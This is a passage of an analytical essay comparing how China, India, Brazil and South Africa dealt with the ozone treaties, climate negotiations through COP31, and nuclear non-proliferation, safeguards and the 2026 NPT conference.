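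In return for this help, developing countries had to accept a stricter treaty. Industrial countries would now eliminate the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving them, and developing countries would follow ten years later. The treaty kept its ban on trade with non-members and extended it to more chemicals. The trade rules also came to cover products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and this threatened Chinese exports. But the London Amendment said that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. A government that did not receive them could notify the other members, who could not begin proceedings against it until they had decided how to respond.

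The hardest issue in the final days of the talks was how developing countries would acquire the new processes. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) describes several days of sometimes heated negotiation over this. Companies had invested heavily in the processes and did not want to give them away. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, then said that the new terms met many of India's concerns.

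Pfluger writes that China and India signed in June 1990, but UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records only that their delegates promised to recommend membership at home. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Brazil had already joined in March 1990, when countries were discussing the Fund but had not agreed on its terms.

Domestic politics helps explain why India took a year longer than China. China's environment agency expected to gain staff, training and authority by running the Fund's projects, and Chinese scientists had pressed the government to act since the mid-1980s. Chinese exporters wanted to keep their foreign markets. India's environment ministry saw the phase-out as expensive and unpopular, its scientists preferred to work on local pollution, and small firms feared bankruptcy. Putnam's account of two-level games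 would predict this difference, because the same foreign offer strengthened a willing group in China but had few supporters in India.

### Compliance after the bargain

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund gave developing countries a reason to join the treaty but also to delay cutting production. A country could expand production during its grace period and later have others pay to convert the factories. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The treaty allowed this, but the Fund's committee eventually stopped such payments. By 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons.

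India complained that the money was coming too slowly. *The phase continues*, a 1995 article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India expected about $2 billion for its phase-out and had received just over $10 million. Contributions later grew, and by early 1999 industrial countries had paid in more than $847 million and the Fund had approved nearly 3,000 projects. China closed its last major CFC plants in 2007, well before the 2010 deadline.

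In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China.

Scientists used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations of the banned CFC jump when polluted air passes over. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, those jumps grew after 2012, while measurements outside Asia were consistent with falling emissions. The scientists used weather data and computer models to trace the plumes to their source, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to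 eastern China*. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any monitoring station.

The gas probably came from new, unreported production. The measurements could not identify the industry, but the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier investigations that pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. The other members imposed no trade penalty on China.

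None of this shows that the Chinese government decided to cheat. The evidence fits better with the problem that Jones and Hameiri describe, in which leaders make a commitment and local officials or companies ignore it. Outside scientists seem to have prompted Beijing to enforce its own ban by exposing the problem, which they could do only because two stations happened to be downwind.

### India's later schedule under the Kigali Amendment

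Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the Protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. China accepted an earlier schedule along with Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, while India negotiated a later one that also covers Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and several other states.

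| | Most industrial countries | China, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia | India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First 10% cut | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

The baseline mattered because every later limit is a percentage of it. If a country's use of HFCs grows by 10% a year, a baseline set four years later is 46% higher. The actual baselines also include an allowance for an older family of gases. India first proposed a baseline of 2028–2030. During the talks, Down To Earth's *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna* reported that India was considering an earlier baseline and wanted industrial countries to do more in exchange, which they had so far refused.

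India's schedule also leaves most of the cuts until the end, requiring a 30% cut by 2042 and an 85% cut by 2047. India accepted a deeper final cut than China in return for starting later, and most of the effort will fall to governments two decades from now.

The Indian government approved ratification of the Kigali Amendment in August 2021, about two months after China ratified it, according to Ravindran and Aggarwal's *Kigali Amendment* (2021). 2026 is the last of India's baseline years, so its companies have had a reason to keep their use of HFCs high until now. The Multilateral Fund still pays for the transition, and governments discussed its funding for 2027–2029 in Bangkok in July (UNEP, *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, 2026).

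### Climate: from Copenhagen to self-set targets

The climate negotiations began by dividing industrial and developing countries more sharply than the ozone talks had. The 1992 UN climate convention recognised "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial countries only, so China, India and Brazil had none, even at a later date. By the time governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what should follow, China had become the largest emitter, and the United States would not accept limits that exempted China.

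Brazil, South Africa, India and China had agreed on a joint position beforehand and became known as the BASIC group. On the last evening their leaders settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord with US President Barack Obama, without the European Union in the room. They accepted the aim of keeping warming below 2°C. China promised to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020, and India promised 20–25%. Brazil and South Africa pledged to hold their emissions below the levels they would otherwise have reached.

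In return, rich countries promised $30 billion over three years and committed to a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. An earlier draft had aimed to halve global emissions by 2050, with an 80% cut by rich countries, but the final accord left out both targets. Together, they would have implied a limit on emissions from all other countries.

The four also resisted outside inspection. They agreed to report on their own actions and submit to international "consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Only projects with foreign support would face full international verification. Several smaller developing countries objected to a deal made without them, so the conference took note of it instead of adopting it.

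The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the pledge system permanent and universal. Every member sets its own target, reports on progress and submits a new target every five years. No court or committee can punish a government that misses its target. The agreement still treats developed and developing countries differently, mainly in its rules on money. Article 9.1 obliges developed countries to provide finance, while other countries contribute only if they choose.

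| Country | Main emissions target | Longer-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| China | Net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Carbon neutrality before 2060 |
| India | Emissions per unit of economic output 45% below 2005 by 2030 | Net zero by 2070 |
| Brazil | Net emissions 59–67% below 2005 by 2035 | Net zero by 2050 |

The percentages in these targets are hard to compare and can mislead. India's target limits emissions per unit of output, so its total emissions can still grow. If its economy tripled while emissions per unit of output fell by 45%, total emissions would rise by 65% (3 × 0.55 = 1.65). China's target is measured from its peak emissions, so a higher peak permits higher emissions in 2035. Brazil has promised an absolute cut from a known year, but its success depends heavily on controlling deforestation, which has risen and fallen with changes of government.

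### The dispute over finance in Belém and Antalya

Industrial countries reached the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late and largely through loans. At Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with a looser call for $1.3 trillion from all sources. India objected as soon as the conference chair declared the deal adopted, calling the sum far too small. Industrial countries wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute too.

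The argument continued at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. According to IndiaSpend's *COP30 concludes a mixed bag*, a bloc that included India and China refused any prescriptive text on a plan for phasing out fossil fuels, while the EU and other rich countries refused further talks on Article 9.1. CSE, an Indian research group, accused the EU and its allies of withholding money for adaptation (protection against the effects of warming) to press their demands for deeper emission cuts.

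COP30 ended with a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035. IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* notes that developing countries had wanted this by 2030 and that the text gave no clear baseline. More than 80 countries backed a fossil fuel roadmap, according to C2ES, an American climate policy group, but the formal decision did not include one. The conference's Brazilian president promised to develop roadmaps for fossil fuels and deforestation on his own authority, according to WRI, a Washington research institute.

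Brazil wanted to lead on climate and launched a fund to pay countries for keeping their tropical forests standing. But Carbon Brief's *COP30* notes that weeks before the conference, the Brazilian government had approved new oil and gas drilling at the mouth of the Amazon.

The COP31 summit in Antalya in November 2026 ended without an overarching agreement. Türkiye and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

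Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. But Carbon Brief reports that vulnerable countries also rejected the pact, which makes it harder to blame only the EU. A pact without clear demands on fossil fuels would have required little of large developing economies, so a willingness to accept it is weak evidence of ambition.

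Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that governments settled 36 agenda items, including changes to the Adaptation Fund, whose board will keep a majority from developing countries. About 80 countries signed a separate pledge to meet 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035. But Chatterjee and Kung report that governments could not agree on guidance for the features of national targets, so targets like those of China and India will remain hard to compare.

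### Why the ozone agreement worked better

Ozone negotiators had far fewer producers to deal with than climate negotiators. By June 1990 the Montreal Protocol's 60 members accounted for more than 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and a modest number of factories made them. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms, steelworks and cleared forests in every country. A government can close a CFC plant with little effect on the rest of the economy, but India cannot quickly do the same with its coal industry.

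Substitutes also arrived in time, although DeSombre shows that adequate ones did not exist in 1987. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for alternatives around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Many substitutes initially cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed customers. A first limit can therefore make later limits cheaper, and the Protocol's members repeatedly tightened their schedules as costs fell.

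Something similar has now happened with electricity, as solar panels and batteries have become cheap. Chinese companies make most of them, so China now has a commercial interest in other countries' emissions cuts that it lacked in 2009. Steel, cement and aviation still have no equally cheap low-carbon alternatives.

Industrial countries have paid roughly $5 billion in total into the Multilateral Fund since 1991. The Baku goal is $300 billion a year, about 60 times that total, and developing countries still consider it inadequate. Donors could promise to cover every agreed cost of replacing CFCs because they could afford it, but no rich government has offered to do the same for coal.

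The trade penalties for ozone and climate differ in origin as well as strength. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were part of a treaty that all its members had accepted, and any country could escape them by joining and receiving help. The nearest climate equivalent is the EU's charge on imports, based on the carbon emitted in making them. The EU designed it alone, and it applies to Indian steel even though India belongs to the Paris Agreement. At Belém, India warned on behalf of the BASIC group and a wider bloc that such measures could become tools of protectionism. The BRICS also object to treating climate as an international security issue, which could lead to other penalties.

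Differences in verification explain less of the gap. CFC-11 has no natural source, so an unexpected rise in its atmospheric concentration means someone is emitting it. Carbon dioxide also moves in and out of forests and oceans, which makes it harder to estimate a country's emissions from atmospheric measurements. But governments can learn most of what matters from fuel records and satellites. If China missed its 2035 target, other governments would probably find out, but the Paris Agreement gives them no way to penalize China.

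### Money, technology and fairness

The sequence of events partly supports the view that rich countries bought China's and India's cooperation on ozone. In 1987 both countries refused a treaty with long deadlines and trade restrictions but no fund. Three years later both agreed to recommend a treaty with a fund. Pfluger concludes that side payments were the dominant factor for both, though he thinks they worked only when combined with the threat of sanctions.

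But the London meeting also brought technology transfer, equal seats on the Fund's committee and a clause tying compliance to support, so the timing does not show how much of the effect came from money. India and industrial countries were still arguing over technology when governments were close to agreeing on a fund. Mexico, which made CFCs itself, had joined when there was no fund, and Brazil joined before governments had agreed on the amount. Both may have expected help, but neither had a guarantee.

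A preliminary study in UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990) put India's extra costs up to 2010 at $1.2 billion, five times the most the Fund could spend on all developing countries in its first three years. The estimate was uncertain. It fell to $120 million if owners could keep refilling old equipment with CFCs, though costs would then continue after 2010. On either figure, India was relying mostly on a promise of future money. It remained a member in 1995 when the payments were disappointing, but staying was easy because its first binding limit did not apply until 1999.

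Finance has so far achieved much less on climate than on ozone. The money promised at Copenhagen helped secure pledges that the BASIC countries chose themselves, but more finance since then has not led them to accept binding limits. This suggests that payments work best when they are tied to particular projects and when countries lose something by staying outside the agreement. A larger offer might still work, since nobody has offered to cover the BASIC countries' full costs.

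India's fairness argument on ozone was strong, even though a government that complains of injustice can also hope for a larger payment. Rich countries had used cheap CFCs to industrialise and were asking others to forgo them. A rule that froze everyone's use would have made the existing inequality permanent. At the London meeting, one developing country's delegate objected that poorer countries would have to hold their production and consumption 70% below the level of developed countries.

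India's next steps suggest that it meant the argument seriously. It accepted the same end point as rich countries, zero CFC use, and bargained over who would pay, who would own the technology and when the cuts would start. It did not claim a right to use CFCs for as long as rich countries had. It also spent the last days in London fighting over technology, which a government interested only in money would have had less reason to do. But technology has commercial value, so the evidence does not completely separate fairness from self-interest.

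DeSombre raises a fair objection to the principle that rich countries should cover every cost. Governments may delay measures they would otherwise have taken, hoping that someone else will pay for them, as China's halon plants illustrate. Eligibility rules can limit this, and the Fund's committee adopted some, but only after the problem had appeared.

On climate, the fairness argument is now much stronger for India than for China. India's emissions per person are less than half the world average, while China's are higher than the European Union's. The Kigali Amendment already gives the two countries different schedules for phasing down HFCs, but the Paris Agreement still doesn't require either to provide climate finance.

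## Nuclear weapons: the choices of India, South Africa and Brazil

India, South Africa and Brazil each spent more than twenty years outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and each developed technology that could be used to build a bomb. India built an arsenal and has never joined. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Brazil agreed to mutual inspections with its rival Argentina in 1991 but did not join the treaty until 1998. Security explains much of the difference, because India had a nuclear-armed neighbour and the other two did not. It explains less well why each government acted when it did, or why Brazil accepted inspectors from Argentina years before it accepted the treaty.

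### The unequal treaty and the test ban

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though it sets no deadline.

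India, Brazil and Argentina all abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text of the NPT in 1968. The treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but sets no date by which the nuclear powers must give up theirs. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gave developing countries more time to reach the same end point as rich ones.

A state that joins the NPT gains mainly from its neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, so membership is worth much less if the neighbour it fears most already has them. For India, that neighbour was China, which tested its first nuclear device in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war.

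The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. It will take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it. India is one of the 44, so its refusal to ratify is enough to keep the treaty out of force. But eight other ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

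### India

India exploded its first device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful explosion and did not build an arsenal for more than a decade. During the test-ban negotiations it demanded that the nuclear powers commit to disarming by a fixed date. When they refused, India blocked the treaty in the Geneva negotiating forum and voted against it in the General Assembly. In May 1998 it announced five tests, and Pakistan answered with its own later that month.

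Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified India's 1998 tests in a letter to US President Bill Clinton that cited the threats from China and Pakistan. Security concerns explain why India wanted nuclear weapons better than they explain why it tested them in 1998, because the tests were not a response to a new danger. China had been a nuclear power for 34 years, and India had already prepared a test in 1995 but held back after American officials confronted it with satellite pictures.

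By then, the test ban also threatened to make any later test far more damaging to India, and voters had brought to power the Bharatiya Janata Party, whose manifesto promised nuclear weapons. Vajpayee ordered the tests within weeks of taking office. Domestic politics therefore best explains the timing of the tests, while the Pakistani programme probably explains the earlier decision to build a usable weapon. Status helps to explain India's refusal to sign. Mukherjee's history of India's Cold War diplomacy traces India's turn against the NPT to the treaty's text, which closed the group of recognised nuclear powers to new members. India made much the same complaint about the test ban in 1996.

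Economic pressure delayed India's nuclear tests but did not prevent them. India had opened its economy after a financial crisis in 1991, and the risk of sanctions was one reason it was cautious about testing in 1995. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years.

India then adopted a policy of no first use, promising to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces. The official 2003 version adds an exception for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons. No outsider can verify such a promise, and in 2019 India's defence minister said future policy would depend on circumstances.

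In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate rules on nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with states that refuse full inspection. India separated its civilian plants from its military ones, opened the civilian plants to IAEA inspection and repeated its promise not to test. It did not have to join the NPT, sign the test ban or stop making material for bombs. The government needed the deal because a uranium shortage was limiting output at India's reactors. Its left-wing allies withdrew their support over the deal, and it survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256.

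India had received much of the benefit meant to encourage countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without joining it. Washington wanted a partner against China and nuclear suppliers wanted a large market, so other governments gained little by continuing to penalise India. Smaller countries cannot count on the same treatment. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one.

### South Africa

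South Africa's white minority government secretly built six bombs from highly enriched uranium during the late 1970s and the 1980s. A seventh was unfinished when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in February 1990, the month he also legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. Workers had taken the bombs apart by the time the country joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public about the programme until March 1993. The IAEA then examined the records and sites and found no sign that any weapon remained.

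At the 2026 NPT review conference, South Africa (2026) said it destroyed its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty "because we saw our security being guaranteed by its provisions". That account comes from the democratic state, whose leaders did not make the decision. De Klerk also began his explanation with security, but he pointed to events in the region. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, where South African forces had been fighting, and Soviet support for South Africa's opponents was fading.

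The other explanations fit the dates equally well. South Africa was isolated and under sanctions, and joining the NPT was a step towards restoring normal trade and diplomacy. The government also knew by 1990 that it might have to hand power to the ANC. Some analysts believe it did not want a black-led government, or that government's foreign allies, to inherit the bomb, though de Klerk denied this.

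De Klerk's secrecy is the most useful evidence for distinguishing these motives. A government that wanted credit for disarming would have disarmed in public, but South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as if it had never had a bomb. It also destroyed most of the programme's technical documents. Both choices are consistent with wanting to leave nothing for a successor, but also with wanting to avoid embarrassment during delicate negotiations at home. Improved security made the bombs dispensable, and the coming change of government probably explains the hurry. The two causes arose within about a year of each other, so nobody can measure how much each mattered.

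The ANC did not reverse the decision to give up nuclear weapons after it took office in 1994. At the 1995 NPT conference, its diplomats helped broker the deal that extended the treaty indefinitely in return for new promises on disarmament. The United States also asked South Africa to give up the uranium from its old bombs, a step that went beyond the rules everyone had accepted and that it asked of no other country. The ANC government resisted these requests and kept the uranium under IAEA inspection.

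### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina were rivals, but they had not fought a war against each other since the early 1850s. Under military rule, each developed a way to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Enrichment makes fuel for reactors and, if continued long enough, material for bombs. Neither country is known to have built a weapon.

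Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Generals still ruled both countries, so democracy cannot explain why the rivalry began to ease. But it helps explain why cooperation went much further after 1985, when civilian presidents in both countries began visiting each other's secret plants. Inspections gave the presidents a way to control their own armed forces' nuclear projects and to reassure their neighbour. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and in 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly sealed a shaft that the military had dug for a possible nuclear test.

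Economic motives grew stronger at about the same time. Argentina and Brazil had heavy debts and wanted foreign technology, and in 1991 they founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay. Access to technology does not fully explain their choices, because they could have joined the NPT at once. Argentina waited until 1995 and Brazil until 1998, four and seven years after they had accepted intrusive inspections. This delay suggests that they objected more to the treaty's inequality than to inspection.

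The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC, carries out these checks from a small headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission. Most inspectors are specialists who normally work for their own country's nuclear bodies, and the agency calls them up for particular visits. Each country's inspectors check the other country's plants.

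The method resembles an audit. Each plant's operator reports its design and keeps an account of its nuclear material, which inspectors compare with what they find. For example, if a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg left. If the inspectors' instruments could be wrong by 1 kg, a measurement of 1,049.6 kg is within the margin of error, but at 1,030 kg the operator must explain where 20 kg went. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency reports any discrepancy to the commission, which asks the government concerned to correct it. If one country breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations.

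A four-party agreement between Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA adds a second layer of inspection. The two agencies often inspect together and share equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion. The IAEA's separate conclusion addresses the concern that the two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's cheating. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of declared material.

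That finding does not cover material a country has failed to declare. The IAEA's Additional Protocol would help inspectors detect such material by giving them more information and wider access, but it is voluntary and Brazil has refused to sign it. Brazil insists that nobody may make signing a condition for exercising rights under the NPT. It is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, which poses an unusual problem because inspectors cannot readily measure fuel inside a vessel at sea. Brazil says the submarine will carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium, and it has been negotiating special procedures with both agencies since 2022.

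ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, would be hard to copy in South Asia. When Brazil and Argentina began inspecting each other, neither had a nuclear weapon and they had already settled their main dispute. India and Pakistan have large arsenals and still dispute Kashmir.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The conflict of May 2025 was the sixth militarised crisis between India and Pakistan since their 1998 tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It began with an attack on 22 April that killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack. India struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan on 7 May, and both sides then used missiles, drones and artillery, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*.

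India tried to limit the conflict by announcing that it had not hit any Pakistani military facilities. Three days later, on 10 May, it struck Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. A Reuters reconstruction in BusinessWorld reports that Pakistan's military confirmed strikes on three bases, and that some Indian strikes used the BrahMos cruise missile. Pakistan believes the missile can carry a nuclear warhead, while India says it carries a conventional one. The two armies agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

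Those events are reasonably well established, but the claims about nuclear danger are much less certain. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found unprecedented amounts of false information about the fighting.

Pakistani officials told journalists on 10 May that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been meant for Washington as much as for Delhi. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by the former Indian diplomat Sood, argues that nuclear signals between India and Pakistan are often "rhetorical noise" meant to raise the perception of risk, without any change in alert levels. There is no public evidence that Pakistan prepared a weapon for use.

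Some Indian media, including Republic World in *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure*, reported that India had bombed Kirana Hills, a site that many observers associate with Pakistan's nuclear programme. India's air force denied hitting it. Rumours of a radiation leak spread, but Marshall (2025) quotes the IAEA's statement that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked.

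A narrower version of the claim is better supported. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that India hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. The strikes do not prove that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, since the bases also host ordinary aircraft, but Pakistani commanders could not have been sure of India's aim. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that American officials became especially worried after a strike on the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces.

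The two governments also disagree about who ended the fighting. The BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump repeatedly took credit for the ceasefire, which irritated Delhi. India rejects outside mediation over Kashmir and says that the two armies agreed the ceasefire directly. Both accounts could be partly true, because American officials telephoned both sides and the final agreement was made over the military hotline. India's account also suits its policy of strategic autonomy.

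Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had exposed Pakistan's "nuclear bluff" during the crisis. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that nuclear weapons neither deterred the fighting nor helped to end it, and that they added the risk that one side would mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

Six crises without nuclear use are weak evidence of safety. If each crisis had a hypothetical 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be about a 74% chance that all six would end without one (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). India's no-first-use policy addresses only part of the danger, because Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in response to a conventional attack.

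### China's growing arsenal

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. They put India at 190 and Pakistan at 170. The Pentagon's estimate for China in 2020 was in the low 200s. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 350 new missile silos in China, most of them in three fields in the northern deserts.

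The 620 figure is uncertain. China has never published the size of its arsenal, and Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the total only by assuming that as many as 160 warheads are meant for the new silos. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but its reports no longer include an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 US military intelligence expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, so it would have to produce more to build a much larger force.

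At the 2026 NPT conference, a Chinese foreign ministry official said that China kept its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and would never use nuclear weapons first. He also accused an unnamed country, plainly the United States, of seeking absolute superiority, building a global missile defence system and stationing weapons close to other nuclear powers (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). These are reasons to want a force that could survive an attack. But China has barely acknowledged that it is adding weapons and has never defined its "minimum".

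Fear of a disabling first strike explains much of what satellites can see of China's nuclear forces. The silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and China still seems to store most warheads away from their launchers. The scholar Tong Zhao gives a more political reason. In Semafor's summary of his argument, Chinese leaders came to believe that apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and they wanted to undermine US confidence in its own dominance. Either motive could lead China to build the same silos, so evidence that it routinely kept warheads on missiles would be a better guide to its intentions than the number of silos.

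China refuses to join the arms control talks that the United States has proposed and says that the countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first. This argument has some force, because the United States and Russia hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads and China about 6%. A freeze at present levels would lock in that inequality, and India made the same objection to a freeze on CFC use in 1987. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the growth of China's arsenal gives the United States a reason not to replace it on the same terms.

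The United States has also accused China of conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. Monitoring stations recorded two tiny seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test, but the test-ban organisation could not determine their cause.

Pakistan still strongly influences India's nuclear planning, but Kristensen and Korda find that India has been investing more in long-range missiles that can reach China. India may also have begun sending a submarine on patrol with nuclear warheads aboard. Any Chinese build-up therefore makes restraint harder for India, and an Indian build-up makes it harder for Pakistan.

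### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Frustrated with Article VI, most developing countries negotiated a treaty without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. It bans members from making, testing, owning, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a fixed date.

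| State | NPT | Test ban | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | joined 1969 | ratified 1999 | ratified 2018 |
| South Africa | joined 1991 | ratified 1999 | ratified 2019 |
| Indonesia | joined 1979 | ratified 2012 | ratified 2024 |
| Brazil | joined 1998 | ratified 1998 | signed 2017 |
| Saudi Arabia | joined 1988 | not signed | voted for the text, not signed |
| Türkiye | joined 1980 | ratified 2000 | not signed |
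| China | joined 1992 | signed 1996 | not signed |
| India | not a member | not signed | not signed |

Nigeria and Thailand have also ratified the prohibition treaty. Brazil was the first country to sign it but had not ratified it by the end of 2025. Türkiye belongs to NATO, and most experts believe that it hosts American nuclear bombs, so joining would mean breaking with its allies' nuclear policy. Membership closely tracks how much a country would have to give up. The treaty's members have no nuclear weapons of their own, and most have no ally's weapons to rely on.

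The treaty cannot directly reduce the world's 12,187 warheads because none of them belongs to a member. Its supporters hope instead to change what governments and the public regard as acceptable. South Africa says that the aim is to "stigmatise and delegitimise" the weapons and that the treaty offers a legal route to the disarmament promised in the NPT. Similar campaigns against landmines influenced some countries that never joined the landmine treaty. But usable nuclear stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026.

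On their own, the treaty's members can still refuse to host nuclear weapons, help the victims of past tests and discourage banks from financing manufacturers. South Africa's ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo was chosen to preside over the treaty's first review conference, held in New York in late 2026. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that the conference made nine decisions by consensus and that 101 states support the treaty.

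Non-nuclear states can also prepare for a time when the nuclear powers are more willing to disarm. Brazil (2026) told the NPT conference that it and Norway had led a UN effort that produced an expert group on verifying disarmament. Work on verification could shorten a future negotiation. Regional treaties offer another kind of protection. Countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia have used them to declare their regions free of nuclear weapons and to ask the nuclear powers for binding promises not to attack them with such weapons.

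### The failed NPT conference of 2026

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a last attempt to save the procedural part (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

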